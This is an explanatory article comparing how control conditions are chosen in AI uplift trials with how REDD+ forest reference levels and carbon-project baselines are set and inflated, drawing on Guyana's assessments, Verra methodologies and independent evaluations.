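# Counterfactual baselines in AI uplift studies compared with REDD+ forest reference levels, and how baselines get inflated

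## What do forest credits and AI uplift trials have in common?

REDD+ schemes reward developing countries, or single projects within them, for reducing carbon emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. AI uplift studies are experiments that measure how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Both calculate their results as the difference between what happened and an estimate of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the project, policy or AI system being evaluated.

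Forest credits and AI uplift trials both measure an effect against a counterfactual, which nobody can observe. Forest schemes estimate it from forecasts, past averages or comparison land, and AI trials estimate it from a control group that works without the AI. Somebody has to choose the forecast, the land or the control group's tools, and the size of the reported effect depends on that choice.

### How REDD+ pays for forests

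Governments agreed the main rules for REDD+ in Warsaw in 2013, under the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). In a national programme, the government reports its country's forest emissions and compares them with a benchmark called the reference level. If emissions are below that level, the country can seek "results-based payments" for the difference. According to UNFCCC's *What is REDD+?*, 67 developing countries have reported REDD+ activities and 21 can now seek such payments.

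Most of the money in the large multilateral funds comes from a few rich countries. Climate Funds Update (2026), a tracker of public climate finance, counts $6.3 billion in pledges since 2008, 49% of it from Norway. Brazil accounts for 28% of approved funding. The Green Climate Fund, which serves developing countries under the Paris Agreement, has approved $748.8 million for 138.4 million tonnes of avoided emissions, or about $5.40 a tonne, according to figures on the UNFCCC web platform. In October 2024 the fund raised its rate from $5 to $8 a tonne, according to UN-REDD's *Three ways to improve results-based payments in tropical forest countries* (2025). Single awards are large enough to matter to a ministry. The Green Climate Fund's *Investing in results to revive Southeast Asia’s Forests* (2026) lists $61.5 million for Lao PDR and $72 million for Viet Nam.

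A single project covers one tract of forest and earns its income by selling carbon credits to companies and others who want to offset their own emissions. Each credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere. The market is called the "voluntary carbon market" because buyers choose to take part. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that credits from avoided deforestation make up nearly a quarter of it. Avoided emissions can't be observed directly, so the number of credits depends on the project's baseline, which is the forest loss expected without the project. The certifier measures the project's effect against that baseline.

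Paying for a saving makes sense only if the saving is additional, meaning it would not have happened anyway. A forest too remote for any logger to reach will stand with or without a carbon project, so credits for it correspond to no change in the atmosphere. Carbon markets have made this problem notorious, but it is much older. *The Additionality Double Standard* (Salzman and Weisbach, 2024) points out that it arises whenever a government subsidises an activity. For instance, a grant for home insulation also goes to owners who had already hired the builders.

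### What an uplift study measures

In a typical uplift study, researchers set people a task and let only the treatment group use an AI system. The control group can usually still use the internet. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts who had run or were running such studies. The interviews covered 16 studies in detail, 15 of them randomised trials. The topics ranged from biological risk and cybersecurity to medicine and software engineering, and the median study had 110 participants.

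Randomisation assigns participants to groups by lottery. If participants chose for themselves, the keenest and most skilled might pick the AI, and their skill would look like an effect of the AI. A lottery spreads skill, motivation and prior knowledge evenly across the groups, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. The control group's average then estimates how the treatment group would have done without AI.

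In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 who had leading AI models and the internet, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

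"Uplift" can be zero or negative, which makes the word slightly unfortunate. It also has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents several uses. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use it for any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute has tied it to harmful tasks carried out by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another, with no human participants. Here, uplift means the change in human performance on a task, in either direction, caused by access to an AI system.

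### The two calculations

For a forest project the sum is:

Avoided loss = baseline loss − observed loss

For a trial it is:

Uplift = result with AI − result in the control condition

Suppose a forest project covers 100,000 hectares. Its developer predicts that without protection the forest would lose 1.5% of its area in a year, or 1,500 hectares. Satellite images show a loss of 0.3%, or 300 hectares, so the project claims to have prevented the loss of the other 1,200. An independent team then finds similar land with no project on it and measures a loss of 0.5% over the same year. At that rate the project's forest would have lost 500 hectares without protection, so a better estimate of the avoided loss is 200 hectares. The project did protect some forest, but it claimed six times that estimate.

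The baseline in this example was three times too high, but the claim was six times too high because the same 300 hectares of observed loss is subtracted from both the baseline and the true counterfactual. If B is the baseline loss, C is the loss that would really have occurred without the project and O is the observed loss, the ratio of claimed to true savings is (B − O) / (C − O). The excess in hectares is always B − C, here 1,000, however well the project performs, but the ratio depends on performance. If the project had stopped all loss, it would have claimed 1,500 hectares against a true 500, which is three times too many. If it had barely worked, with 450 hectares lost, it would have claimed 1,050 against a true 50, which is 21 times too many. A very high ratio can therefore come from a badly inflated baseline, an ineffective project or both. If a project loses more forest than the comparison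 land, the ratio is meaningless.

These invented rates are plausible. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, compared two sets of estimates for 17 real projects. The median avoided loss in the projects' certified documents was 0.95% of the forest a year. When measured afterwards against similar unprotected land, it was 0.18%.

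In an equally simple trial, 200 novices are split at random into two groups of 100. One group gets the internet and a new AI model, and 40 finish the task. The other gets the internet alone, and 25 finish. The uplift is 15 percentage points. If the organisers had instead let the control group use an older AI model, already on sale, and 35 had finished, the uplift would have been 5 points, although the new model and the people using it performed exactly the same.

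With a hundred people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the 15-point result runs from about 2 to 28 points, so the researchers could report an effect. Around the 5-point result it runs from about −8 to 18, so they would have to report that they had found no clear difference. A better-equipped control group therefore shrinks the estimate and, unless the researchers also recruit many more people, can leave them unable to distinguish it from zero. Half of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had around 110 participants or fewer.

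Raising the baseline makes a forest claim bigger, while raising the control group's score makes AI uplift smaller. A seller of forest credits therefore benefits from a high forecast of forest loss. A developer that wants to show its model adds little danger benefits from a well-equipped control group, while a developer advertising productivity benefits from a poorly equipped one. A forest baseline that is too high is "inflated", but AI studies need a more general term because the bias can go either way. Here, a "favourable" baseline is one moved, up or down, in the direction that suits whoever set it.

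### What randomisation settles and what it leaves open

The comparison has a limit, because the two fields get their baselines differently. No one can observe a forest counterfactual, since the same hectares cannot both have a project and lack one. The best evaluators can do is a quasi-experimental evaluation, which compares the project with similar untreated land. The evaluations that Swinfield and colleagues gathered match land on traits such as elevation, slope, remoteness and past forest loss. But projects were not assigned to forests at random, so two tracts that match on every measured trait may still differ in an unmeasured one, such as what a rancher would pay for the land. These methods did well on simulated landscapes where researchers knew the true answer, which is good evidence for them but weaker than observing the real alternative.

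A randomised trial comes much closer to observing the counterfactual. No participant works both with and without the AI, so researchers can't see how the same person would have done in the other condition, but they can observe a comparable group working without it. This lets them measure how novices manage unaided instead of forecasting it.

The uplift a trial measures depends on what its control group was allowed to use. Hong and colleagues let their control group use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and read online forums but not post on them. They blocked email, messaging and AI models, the last on both the laptops and the network. Such choices are getting harder because search engines now build AI into their results. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) suggests that researchers may have to bar the control group from some search engines to keep a clear contrast with the AI group.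 The control group then works under conditions few people outside a laboratory still face. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that a measured effect is "always relative to something" and that controls will always have some technology available. The expert gave the example of programmers, who had autocomplete long before they had AI assistants.

In the invented forest, the loss without the project had one true value, and the developer's figure of 1,500 hectares was wrong. In the invented trial, both results are correct. Fifteen points is the effect of giving participants the new model as well as the internet, and 5 points is the effect of replacing an older model with a newer one. Readers are misled, by mistake or on purpose, when somebody reports one result as the answer to the other question.

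Paskov and colleagues distinguish two terms that many writers use interchangeably. A control condition is the comparison group inside one study, used to identify the AI's effect. A baseline is a reference point for judging the size of that effect, across studies or over time. In the invented trial, "internet alone" is a control condition. If a safety team then asks how much more novices can do today than they could with the tools of 2023, those tools are the baseline, even if no group in the trial used them. The team can match the two by giving its control group only the tools people had in 2023. If it instead runs the trial against last year's model, the two differ, and it would be wrong to quote the result as the whole change since 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, found them inconsistent in specifying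 whether the baseline includes AI models already available.

Forest accounting has no such pair of terms. In the documents of certified projects, "baseline" means the counterfactual scenario, whose figure is used directly in the subtraction. It therefore has the same role in the calculation as a trial's control condition, but it does not come from a control group.

A partial remedy for AI studies is to state the comparison in every claim. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template sentence that covers the population and task, the type of AI access, the effect size, the counterfactual and the period. For the biology trial, it would read roughly: "Among novices attempting a virus-making workflow, access to the leading models of mid-2025 changed the completion rate by −1.4 percentage points, compared with the same internet without AI, over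 eight weeks." The template also requires a confidence interval. Hong and colleagues give theirs for a ratio: the AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Readers can then see which baseline the researchers used, but not whether it was the right one.

Nobody appears to have compared forest baselines with AI uplift studies in print before, so critics have not yet tested the comparison. Researchers who design uplift studies have borrowed their methods from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. They can also learn from forest credits, a market in which sellers helped set their own baselines and outsiders later measured the results. Such examples are harder to find in the other fields. Swinfield and colleagues could draw on six independent evaluations covering 44 projects. An uplift study is much harder to revisit,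 because testing another model means recruiting a new group of people.

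## How do countries and forest projects set reference levels?

Under REDD+, a government proposes its own reference level and a project developer drafts its own baseline. Each earns more if the figure is higher. Published rules and outside reviewers limit what they can propose, but some rules give them much more discretion than others.

### The UN rules

The core rule for national reference levels dates from 2009, when governments agreed that developing countries should set their levels transparently, "taking into account historic data, and adjust for national circumstances". The text is in UNFCCC's *Key decisions relevant for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation* (2016), a collection of the REDD+ decisions. In 2011 governments agreed to express the levels in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, a unit that converts methane and other greenhouse gases into the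 amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

The decisions let each country choose how to calculate its reference level. They don't set the length of the reference period, specify whether to use a past average or a trend, or limit the size of adjustments. A government can argue that national circumstances, such as a planned road or a mining boom, will push its future emissions above past levels.

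In return for flexible rules, a country must give outsiders enough data and detail about its method to rebuild its reference level. It must explain any adjustment, state which definition of forest it used, and justify leaving out any "pool", meaning a store of carbon such as living trees, dead wood or soil. Governments deliberately kept the rules flexible because countries have very different capabilities. They endorsed a "step-wise approach" in which a country starts with the data it has and improves the level later. It can begin with one region while it works towards a national figure.

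### What the UN assessors may and may not do

Two land-use experts, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, assess each submission. Neither may be a citizen of the country being assessed or be funded by its government. They examine how the government used historical data, whether the figures match its greenhouse gas inventory, and whether the submission is transparent, complete, consistent and accurate. They can ask questions and suggest corrections, and the government may then change its reference level.

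The procedure gives assessors no way to reject a level or impose a lower one. The agreed purpose of the assessment is a "facilitative, non-intrusive, technical exchange of information", and assessors must not judge the domestic policies behind a level. The government has twelve weeks to respond to their draft report. The assessors then publish a final version with the assessed figure and a list of possible improvements.

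Guyana's latest submission is a good test of the procedure because its first version contained a very large mistake. The proposed level in Government of Guyana's *Guyana's Revised Forest Reference Level 2023* (2024) was 141.9 million tonnes a year. Most of that was carbon dioxide that Guyana's growing trees absorb. The government had added these removals to its emissions instead of subtracting them. The table shows what changed during the assessment, using figures from that submission and from UNFCCC's *Report on the technical assessment of the proposed forest reference level* (2025).

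| Million tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year | Proposed, December 2024 | After assessment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average emissions, 2018–2022 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Adjustment for national circumstances | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| Removals by standing forest | 106.5, added to the total | −68.1, reported separately |
| Reference level for emissions | 141.9 (removals included) | 32.7 |

The assessors checked Guyana's calculations carefully and found that it had counted all the carbon lost from cleared soil in the year of clearing, whereas international guidance spreads the loss over time. Correcting this cut the estimate from 67.0 to 4.2 tonnes per hectare a year. They also found that the growth rate used to calculate removals left out trees that die naturally. But they told Guyana that it had understated soil losses from mining, and that a late change to its deforestation figures would now make them too low.

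The assessors did not change the adjustment, which raises the reference level to nearly three times Guyana's historical emissions and makes up two thirds of the final level. When they asked for the reasoning, Guyana cited growing pressure from infrastructure, population and high gold and timber prices. It also pointed out that deforestation had reached one of its highest rates, 0.079% of the forest, in 2012, when gold prices peaked. It said it had therefore chosen 0.1% "to be conservative". The assessors commended Guyana for the extra information and did not list the adjustment among the points for improvement.

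Guyana's final level assumes an annual loss of about 0.15% of its forest carbon, which is further above that peak than 0.1% would be. Guyana reached this level by adding 0.1% of the carbon stock to its past emissions, which were already about 0.05% of the stock. Carbon lost and area cleared are different measures, since the carbon figure includes damage to forest that remains standing, but Guyana's answer doesn't explain why the 0.1% should be added to past emissions.

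If Guyana's emissions stay at their recent average, it will record 21.7 million tonnes of "results" every year. At the Green Climate Fund's rate of $8 a tonne, that would be worth about $173 million if a funder agreed to pay for all of it. The assessors concluded that the submission was transparent, complete and in overall accordance with the guidelines. That may well be right, because the guidelines are mainly about disclosure. Disclosure shows readers how Guyana built its level but not whether emissions would have reached it, and the reporting template for AI trials has the same limit.

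### The World Bank's tighter limits

Guyana took its 0.1% figure from the World Bank. The bank's Forest Carbon Partnership Facility runs a Carbon Fund that pays for emission reductions across whole countries or regions. The fund's participants approved its rules, the *Carbon Fund Methodological Framework*, on 9 December 2013.

These rules settle much of what the UN decisions leave open. The reference period should be about ten years, and may be as long as fifteen only with a convincing justification. The reference level may not exceed average annual emissions over that period, so a country whose losses have been rising can't project that rise into the future. But countries that still have high forest cover and have had minimal long-term deforestation may exceed their average by up to 0.1% of the forest's carbon stock a year, if they can show that circumstances have changed and that future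 losses are likely to exceed past ones.

The cap is one thousandth of the carbon stored in the standing forest, regardless of past emissions, so countries that have lost the least forest benefit most. In its submission, Guyana reports 17.84 million hectares of forest, with 331 tonnes of carbon per hectare including the soil. That is equivalent to about 21.65 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, after multiplying the carbon by 44/12. The cap is therefore 21.65 million tonnes, twice what the country emitted from its forests in an average recent year.

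The World Bank's figure is a ceiling on adjustments that a country has justified in some other way, but Guyana used it as its estimate. Guyana also used a reference period of five years, half the length the fund normally expects. The UN rules don't prevent a government from using only part of another body's method.

In 2015 Guyana sent the Carbon Fund an outline for a programme of its own. REDD-Monitor's *Will the World Bank fund Guyana's hot air proposal?* (2015) broke down the reductions on offer. About 2 million tonnes would come from mining, 1.3 million from forestry, and the other 19.5 million, or 86% of the total, from the upward adjustment. REDD-Monitor, a blog hostile to carbon trading, called this "cooking the books". The breakdown supports the narrower point that most of the offered reductions required no change in what miners and loggers did. Whether they were worth paying for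 depends on how much forest Guyana would otherwise have lost.

### Why countries with little deforestation get more than their history

Payments based only on past emissions offer almost nothing to a country that has kept its forest. If it emitted 10 million tonnes a year, it can be paid for cutting at most 10 million tonnes a year, however large the forest. A neighbour that has spent a decade clearing land gets a high reference level and can earn money by clearing less. Loggers and miners may also move from countries that are paid to stop them to countries that are not.

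Countries that have lost little forest can start losing more, too. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, cites a common definition of a "high forest, low deforestation" country as one that is at least half covered by forest and loses it more slowly than the global average. Six countries dropped out of this category between 2010 and 2019, which is evidence that low losses may not last but gives little help in predicting losses in any particular country.

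Guyana's first reference level came from a formula meant to solve the incentive problem. Government of Guyana's *Reference Level Proposal* (2015) sets it out as a weighted average:

Reference level = α × own past emissions + (1 − α) × emissions at the global average rate

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The second term is what the country would emit if it lost forest carbon at the same rate as the world as a whole. Guyana proposed a simple average of the two terms, so α was one half.

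The formula can be fair across the world even though it is generous to Guyana. Suppose two countries have equal areas of forest, and one loses 0.03% a year while the other loses 1.01%, for an average of 0.52%. If the formula gives equal weight to a country's own rate and the average, their reference levels are 0.275% and 0.765%. The first level is far above that country's historical rate and the second is below, but together they add up to 1.04%, the same as the actual losses. This works only if both countries accept the formula, and countries with high losses have a strong incentive to use their own history instead. If the second country does so, the two levels add up to 1.285%, and the countries can claim savings even when nothing has changed in either forest.

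Guyana's agreement with Norway used almost exactly these figures. The two governments averaged Guyana's loss rate for 2000–2009, 0.03%, with a developing-country average of 0.52%, and got a baseline for payments of 0.275%, about nine times Guyana's past rate. They recognised that without a worldwide system Guyana could earn large sums while deforestation increased, so they agreed to reduce the payments if annual loss went above 0.056%, the rate in 2010, and to stop them if it reached 0.1%. By 2015 Norway had paid $150 million in four instalments.

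Guyana proposed 46.3 million tonnes a year to the UN, using a version of the formula without the brake. The proposal divided this total among expected causes, with 49% for mining, 20% for forestry, 18% for alternative energy projects such as hydropower, and 9% for infrastructure, including a road to Brazil. This made an average of two rates look like a forecast of particular mines and roads. UNFCCC's *Report of the technical assessment of the proposed forest reference emission level* describes the data as transparent, complete and in overall accordance with the guidelines, much as the report ten years later does.

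Later measurements put Guyana's average emissions for 2018–2022 at 11.0 million tonnes, less than a quarter of that first level, even though the newer count covers more causes of loss, more carbon pools and more gases. The simpler explanation is that the first level was a poor estimate of what would have happened without the forest policies Guyana had in place during those years. The policies could in principle explain the gap, but they would have had to prevent three quarters of the expected emissions in a country where emissions had been low before they began.

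The Government of Guyana's *Submission for UN REDD Info Hub* shows how a new reference level changes reported results. For 2012, Guyana reported a result of 13.3 million tonnes against a level of 18.6 million. For 2013, the first year under the new level, it reported 30.1 million against 46.3 million. The result is the level minus emissions, so emissions were about 5.2 million tonnes in 2012 and 16.2 million in 2013. The reported result more than doubled even though emissions tripled. Guyana probably counted more sources of emissions in 2013, so the two years are not strictly comparable.

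Norway paid for only 8.6 million of the 30.1 million tonnes. Funders don't have to base payment on a country's reference level. A background paper from the Forest Carbon Partnership Facility describes a separate "crediting baseline", which a funder could set below the reference level so that the country contributes some of the effort, or above it to encourage countries with little deforestation. The distinction is useful because a reference level is often used both to estimate the counterfactual and to determine how much a country earns for keeping its forest. A generous level may be good policy for setting payments but a poor estimate of the counterfactual. The donor has little reason to object to a high level, since it also lets the donor report more avoided emissions for the same money.

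### How a project builds its baseline

Forest projects usually protect standing forest that has had almost no clearing, so averaging a site's own past losses would give a baseline close to zero. The project developer instead looks at a reference area, land outside the project where people have already been clearing forest, and assumes that without the project, people would have cleared its forest in the same way.

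Most existing projects did this under four methodologies (VM0006, VM0007, VM0009 and VM0015) approved by Verra, which runs the world's largest certification scheme for voluntary carbon credits. West, Bomfim and Haya (2024) critiqued them step by step in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*.

The developer first picks a methodology. It then draws a reference area that must resemble the project in features such as slope, soil, roads, land ownership and the people doing the clearing. Next it measures forest loss there over a reference period, typically about ten years, and uses an average or a statistical model to forecast future loss. Finally it works out how much of that forecast loss to assign to the project. The Brazilian branch of the Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, notes that developers could choose the areas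 and periods used in the models. Verra's newer methodology, VM0048, removes most of these choices.

There are two ways to do the last step. Suppose a reference area of 1 million hectares includes a project of 100,000 hectares, and the whole area is forecast to lose 10,000 hectares a year. Under VM0006 and VM0009, the developer applies the rate proportionally. The project has a tenth of the land, so its baseline is a loss of 1,000 hectares a year. Under VM0007 and VM0015, the developer maps deforestation risk, ranks every patch of forest, and assigns the 10,000 hectares to the riskiest patches first. Only the assigned patches inside the project count toward its baseline. That baseline might be 4,000 hectares if the map shows high risk along a road at the project's edge, but only 100 if the developer gives more weight to distance from existing farms.

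| | How similar must the reference area be? | How may the developer forecast loss? | What test must the forecast pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VM0006 | Within ±10% of the project on most features | Past average, or a regression over time | Trend must be statistically significant; if it is rising, use the low end of the forecast |
| VM0007 | Within ±20% for the area that supplies the rate, ±30% for the area that supplies the map | Past average, a linear or curved trend, or population growth | Trend must be significant and explain at least 75% of the variation (50% if based on population) |
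| VM0009 | No set range | Logistic regression, an S-shaped curve over time | None |
| VM0015 | Within ±10% on most features | Past average, a linear or curved trend, or any other simulation | None stated |

Of the 44 projects that Swinfield and colleagues reviewed, 15 used VM0007, 15 used VM0015, 11 used VM0006 and 3 used VM0009.

VM0009 has the loosest rules about the reference area. One of its projects, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, used an area about 650 km away that appears to have had more people and better access to markets. VM0009 also forecasts forest loss with an S-shaped curve that accelerates at first, so a modest upward trend before the project can become a steep forecast after it starts. West and colleagues also found that the formula counts time from the project's start date, which produces an artificial jump in expected loss in the first year.

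VM0006 has the most conservative rules. It uses the low end of a rising forecast and also lowers expected loss as forest becomes scarce. VM0015 includes a milder form of this second reduction. When the developer uses a past average, the annual percentage loss stays fixed but applies only to the remaining forest. At 1% a year, a forest of 100,000 hectares loses 1,000 hectares in the first year and 990 in the second.

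The similarity rules in the table cover only what the developer measures and reports, so they are less strict than they look. Swinfield and colleagues found that reference areas were generally easier to reach and less forested than the project areas they were meant to represent.

West and colleagues tested how much the choice of methodology matters by building seven baselines for each of four certified projects, using options that the four methodologies allow. On average, a project's highest baseline was more than 14 times its lowest. A project in Peru had an official baseline of 17,056 hectares over its first five years, while the alternatives ranged from 2,843 to 21,466 hectares.

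Risk maps caused some of the widest gaps between baselines. For a project in Brazil, West and colleagues kept the methodology (VM0007), the land and the past loss rate the same and changed only the algorithm that drew the map. A neural network placed 8,713 hectares of forest loss inside the project over five years, while an algorithm that compares each patch with places already cleared placed 320 there. In Peru, the neural network gave the lower figure. Since neither algorithm always gives the higher baseline, a developer who wanted the higher one would have to run both and compare.

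VM0007 and VM0015 contain a safeguard against this. The developer has to make several maps, test each against clearing that has already happened, and keep the most accurate. The usual score runs from 0%, when none of the predicted clearing matches the real clearing, to 100% for a perfect match. Early versions of both methodologies required at least 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the type of landscape. Later versions replaced these thresholds with a much lower one, tied to how much of the reference area had changed. In an earlier review of nine projects, the best score was 11.7%, and three projects scored below 1%. High scores are rare in this kind of modelling, so the original thresholds may have been unrealistic, but a map that scores below 1% is a poor basis for deciding which forest was in danger.

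Of the 28 alternative baselines, 23 were lower than the project's official one. This is what we would expect if developers chose options that produced high baselines, but it doesn't prove they did, because West and colleagues studied only four projects and sometimes used different data from the developers. The 28 alternatives show how widely the permitted baselines varied, but none of them is the true counterfactual.

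### One history, several baselines

An example shows how this can happen without anyone falsifying data. Suppose a country lost this much forest each year for ten years, in thousands of hectares: 10, 10, 12, 12, 14, 16, 20, 24, 22 and 20. In the eleventh year, with a REDD+ programme under way, it loses 18. How much forest did the programme save?

| Baseline for year 11 | Expected loss | Saving if 18 are lost |
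|---|---|---|
| Ten-year average | 16.0 | None |
| Average of the last five years | 20.4 | 2.4 |
| Low end of the trend forecast | 21.4 | 3.4 |
| Linear trend | 24.7 | 6.7 |

The trend is a straight line fitted through all ten years, which rises by about 1.58 a year and reaches 24.7 in year 11. It easily passes the statistical tests in VM0007 because it is significant and explains 85% of the variation. The "low end" is the bottom of the 95% confidence interval around that line, which is roughly what VM0006 requires. If an analyst used the wider interval for a single future year, the low end would be 18.8 and the saving only 0.8.

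Under the UN rules, the country could propose any of these baselines as long as it explained how it calculated the figure. The World Bank's fund would normally limit the country to the ten-year average, which would leave it with no emission reductions to sell. If the figures came from a project's reference area, a developer using VM0007 or VM0015 could choose between the ten-year average and the full trend.

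The gap widens if the baseline stays in place for several years. Suppose the country loses 18 thousand hectares in each of the next five years, or 90 thousand in total. The straight-line baseline keeps rising and reaches 31 thousand hectares in the fifth year, so the claimed saving over the five years grows to about 49 thousand hectares. The claimed saving is 12 thousand hectares with the five-year average and still zero with the ten-year average.

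None of these baselines is obviously right. Loss peaked at 24 thousand hectares in the eighth year and then fell by 2 a year, so the 18 lost in year 11 is what the country would have lost anyway if that decline had continued. In that case the programme saved nothing, and every baseline above 18 is inflated. But perhaps clearing fell only because beef prices were low for two years, and would have jumped back to 24 without the programme. Then, under the ten-year average, the country would get no payment for a real saving of 6 thousand hectares. Telling which explanation is true takes more than the ten figures. Someone has to find out why clearing slowed, or watch what happens on similar land without a programme.

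## How far were forest baselines inflated, and at which step?

Since 2020, several research teams have compared certified forest projects with similar land that had no project. They found that most projects slowed deforestation, but by much less than claimed. Swinfield and colleagues combined six of these evaluations and found that the projects' total claim was nearly 11 times the independent estimate. They attribute most of the excess to the choice of reference area and the forecast, but how much each contributed is far less certain.

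### How evaluators find comparable land

Project developers set their baselines ex ante, before the years the baselines cover. Evaluators set theirs ex post, by measuring how much forest was lost in those years on land without a project. If beef prices fall or a government starts enforcing its forest laws, clearing slows on that land too, so the project gets no credit for the slowdown. The main difficulty is finding land where deforestation matches what would have happened on the project's land without the project.

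Matching does this by pairing small pieces of land. Swinfield and colleagues used a version called PACT, which pairs satellite pixels of 30 by 30 metres. For each sampled pixel in a project, a program searches for pixels in the same country and ecological region that had the same type of land cover when the project began and five and ten years earlier. It then picks the candidate most similar in elevation, slope, nearby forest cover and travel time to healthcare, a stand-in for access to markets. Partners must lie at least 5 km from the project, because loggers who can't clear the project's land may clear land nearby instead.

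The team then checks that the two sets of land are alike on average, using the standardised mean difference:

Difference = (average of comparison land − average of project land) / typical spread

It discards any set where the result is above 0.25 or below −0.25. If the project's land averaged 20 hours from a clinic, the comparison land averaged 18, and the spread was 10 hours, the result would be −0.2 and the set would pass.

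A synthetic control works with whole areas. There may be no single tract that resembles a large project, so the evaluator blends several untreated "donor" areas. A program chooses their weights so that the blend's past forest loss follows the project's as closely as possible:

Estimated counterfactual = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + …

Each D is the loss in one donor area, and each w is that area's weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

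Suppose a project's land lost 0.3%, 0.4% and 0.5% of its forest in the three years before the project began. One donor area lost 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4%, and another lost 0.6%, 0.7% and 0.8%. A blend of 75% of the first and 25% of the second matches the project's losses in all three years. The next year, the first donor area loses 0.3% and the second 0.5%, so the blend loses 0.35%. If the project loses 0.25%, it has avoided 0.10 percentage points of loss. A developer who had extended the old trend to a baseline of 0.6% would have claimed 0.35 points of avoided loss.

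The method assumes that areas whose forest losses moved together before the project would have kept moving together without it. Evaluators can't test this for the project years, but they can test it on earlier years by fitting the blend to the first half of the history and checking whether it predicts the second half.

### What the evaluations found

*Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (West, Börner and colleagues, 2020) used synthetic controls built from properties in Brazil's rural land registry. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) covered Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries, which had no comparable registry. For each project, it selected comparison areas for the synthetic control from 1,000 circles of the project's size, placed at random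 across the country. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also used synthetic controls, for a larger set of projects. Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño's team used matching instead, first with pixels in 2022 and then with 7.1-hectare plots in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026).

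| Evaluation | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues, 2020 | 12 projects in Brazil | One project significantly reduced forest loss |
| West and colleagues, 2023 | 26 sites in six countries | Six sites showed some evidence of a reduction; about 6% of expected credits reflected real savings |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, 2022 study | 40 projects | Loss was 0.22 percentage points a year lower on average |
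| Tang and colleagues, 2025 | 52 projects in 12 countries | 19% met their reported targets |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, 2026 | 36 projects, 23 with usable claims | Loss was 0.26 points a year lower on average; projects claimed 3.9 times the estimated savings |

The evaluations disagree less than these results suggest. The 2022 matching study found that projects lost about 0.2% of their forest a year, while similar land lost 0.4%. The 2023 study by West and colleagues found average reductions of almost the same size in Peru and Africa, 0.22 and 0.20 percentage points, but neither was statistically significant. They attribute this to their small sample, since matching compares thousands of pixels and a synthetic control compares one project with one blend of other areas. The estimated reductions were also small compared with the baselines. The average Peruvian project avoided an estimated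 686 hectares of loss a year, while its baseline assumed a loss of 3,661.

To get the 6% figure, West and colleagues counted the savings of every project without a significant reduction as zero. Those projects accounted for 63.2 million of the 89 million credits that developers had expected to generate by 2020. The rule removes chance differences, but also real savings too small to detect, so 6% is probably too low if many projects had small real savings. In a larger study, Tang and colleagues found that real forest preservation backed 13.2% of the credits, according to Eos, a science news magazine.

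In Brazil, a change in national policy explains part of the gap. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell sharply between 2004 and 2012 as the government cracked down on clearing, but most of the projects' baselines assumed that earlier losses would continue, so the projects claimed reductions that the government had achieved. A developer acting in good faith can inflate a baseline this way. Only one project, on the land of the Suruí people, had a baseline lower than its synthetic control. It had used a model built with local participation instead of extending past losses.

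The other six countries had no national decline on that scale. West and colleagues suggest instead that developers misjudged future threats, that rules fixing baselines for ten years prevented adjustments for new conditions, and that some developers may have inflated baselines on purpose to sell more credits. Comparing forecasts with later forest loss can't distinguish between these explanations.

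### The dispute over the 2023 results

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) rebutted the 2023 study in detail in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* and called for it to be retracted or heavily revised. Edward Mitchard works at Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one of his co-authors sat on an advisory group at Verra, the certifier. These ties are a reason to check the objections closely, but some of the objections are good.

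Two of the criticisms concern the arithmetic. West and colleagues compared real savings with the 89 million credits that developers expected, though Verra had issued only about 65 million. They also counted some pre-project clearing in the baselines, which made each hectare saved appear to hold less carbon than it did. Mitchard and colleagues calculate that correcting both errors raises the share of credits backed by real savings from 6.1% to 9.8%. This is a large correction, but about nine in ten credits remain unsupported.

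The satellite data is a bigger problem. West and colleagues used Global Forest Change, a worldwide map of forest loss whose makers warn against measuring areas by simply counting its pixels. Suppose the map detects a share d of real clearing and wrongly marks a share f of standing forest as cleared. If the errors are the same in two areas of equal size, the difference in loss between them will appear as:

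Measured difference = (d − f) × true difference

For wet tropical forest, the map's makers estimated d at 0.83 and f at 0.002, so a true saving of 1,000 hectares would be measured as 828. Another study implies values of 0.19 and 0.08 for the drier woodlands of southern and eastern Africa, where the same saving would be measured as only 110 hectares. Adjusting for the wet-forest error would raise the corrected 9.8% to about 12%, while adjusting for the dry-woodland error could overturn the result for a project there.

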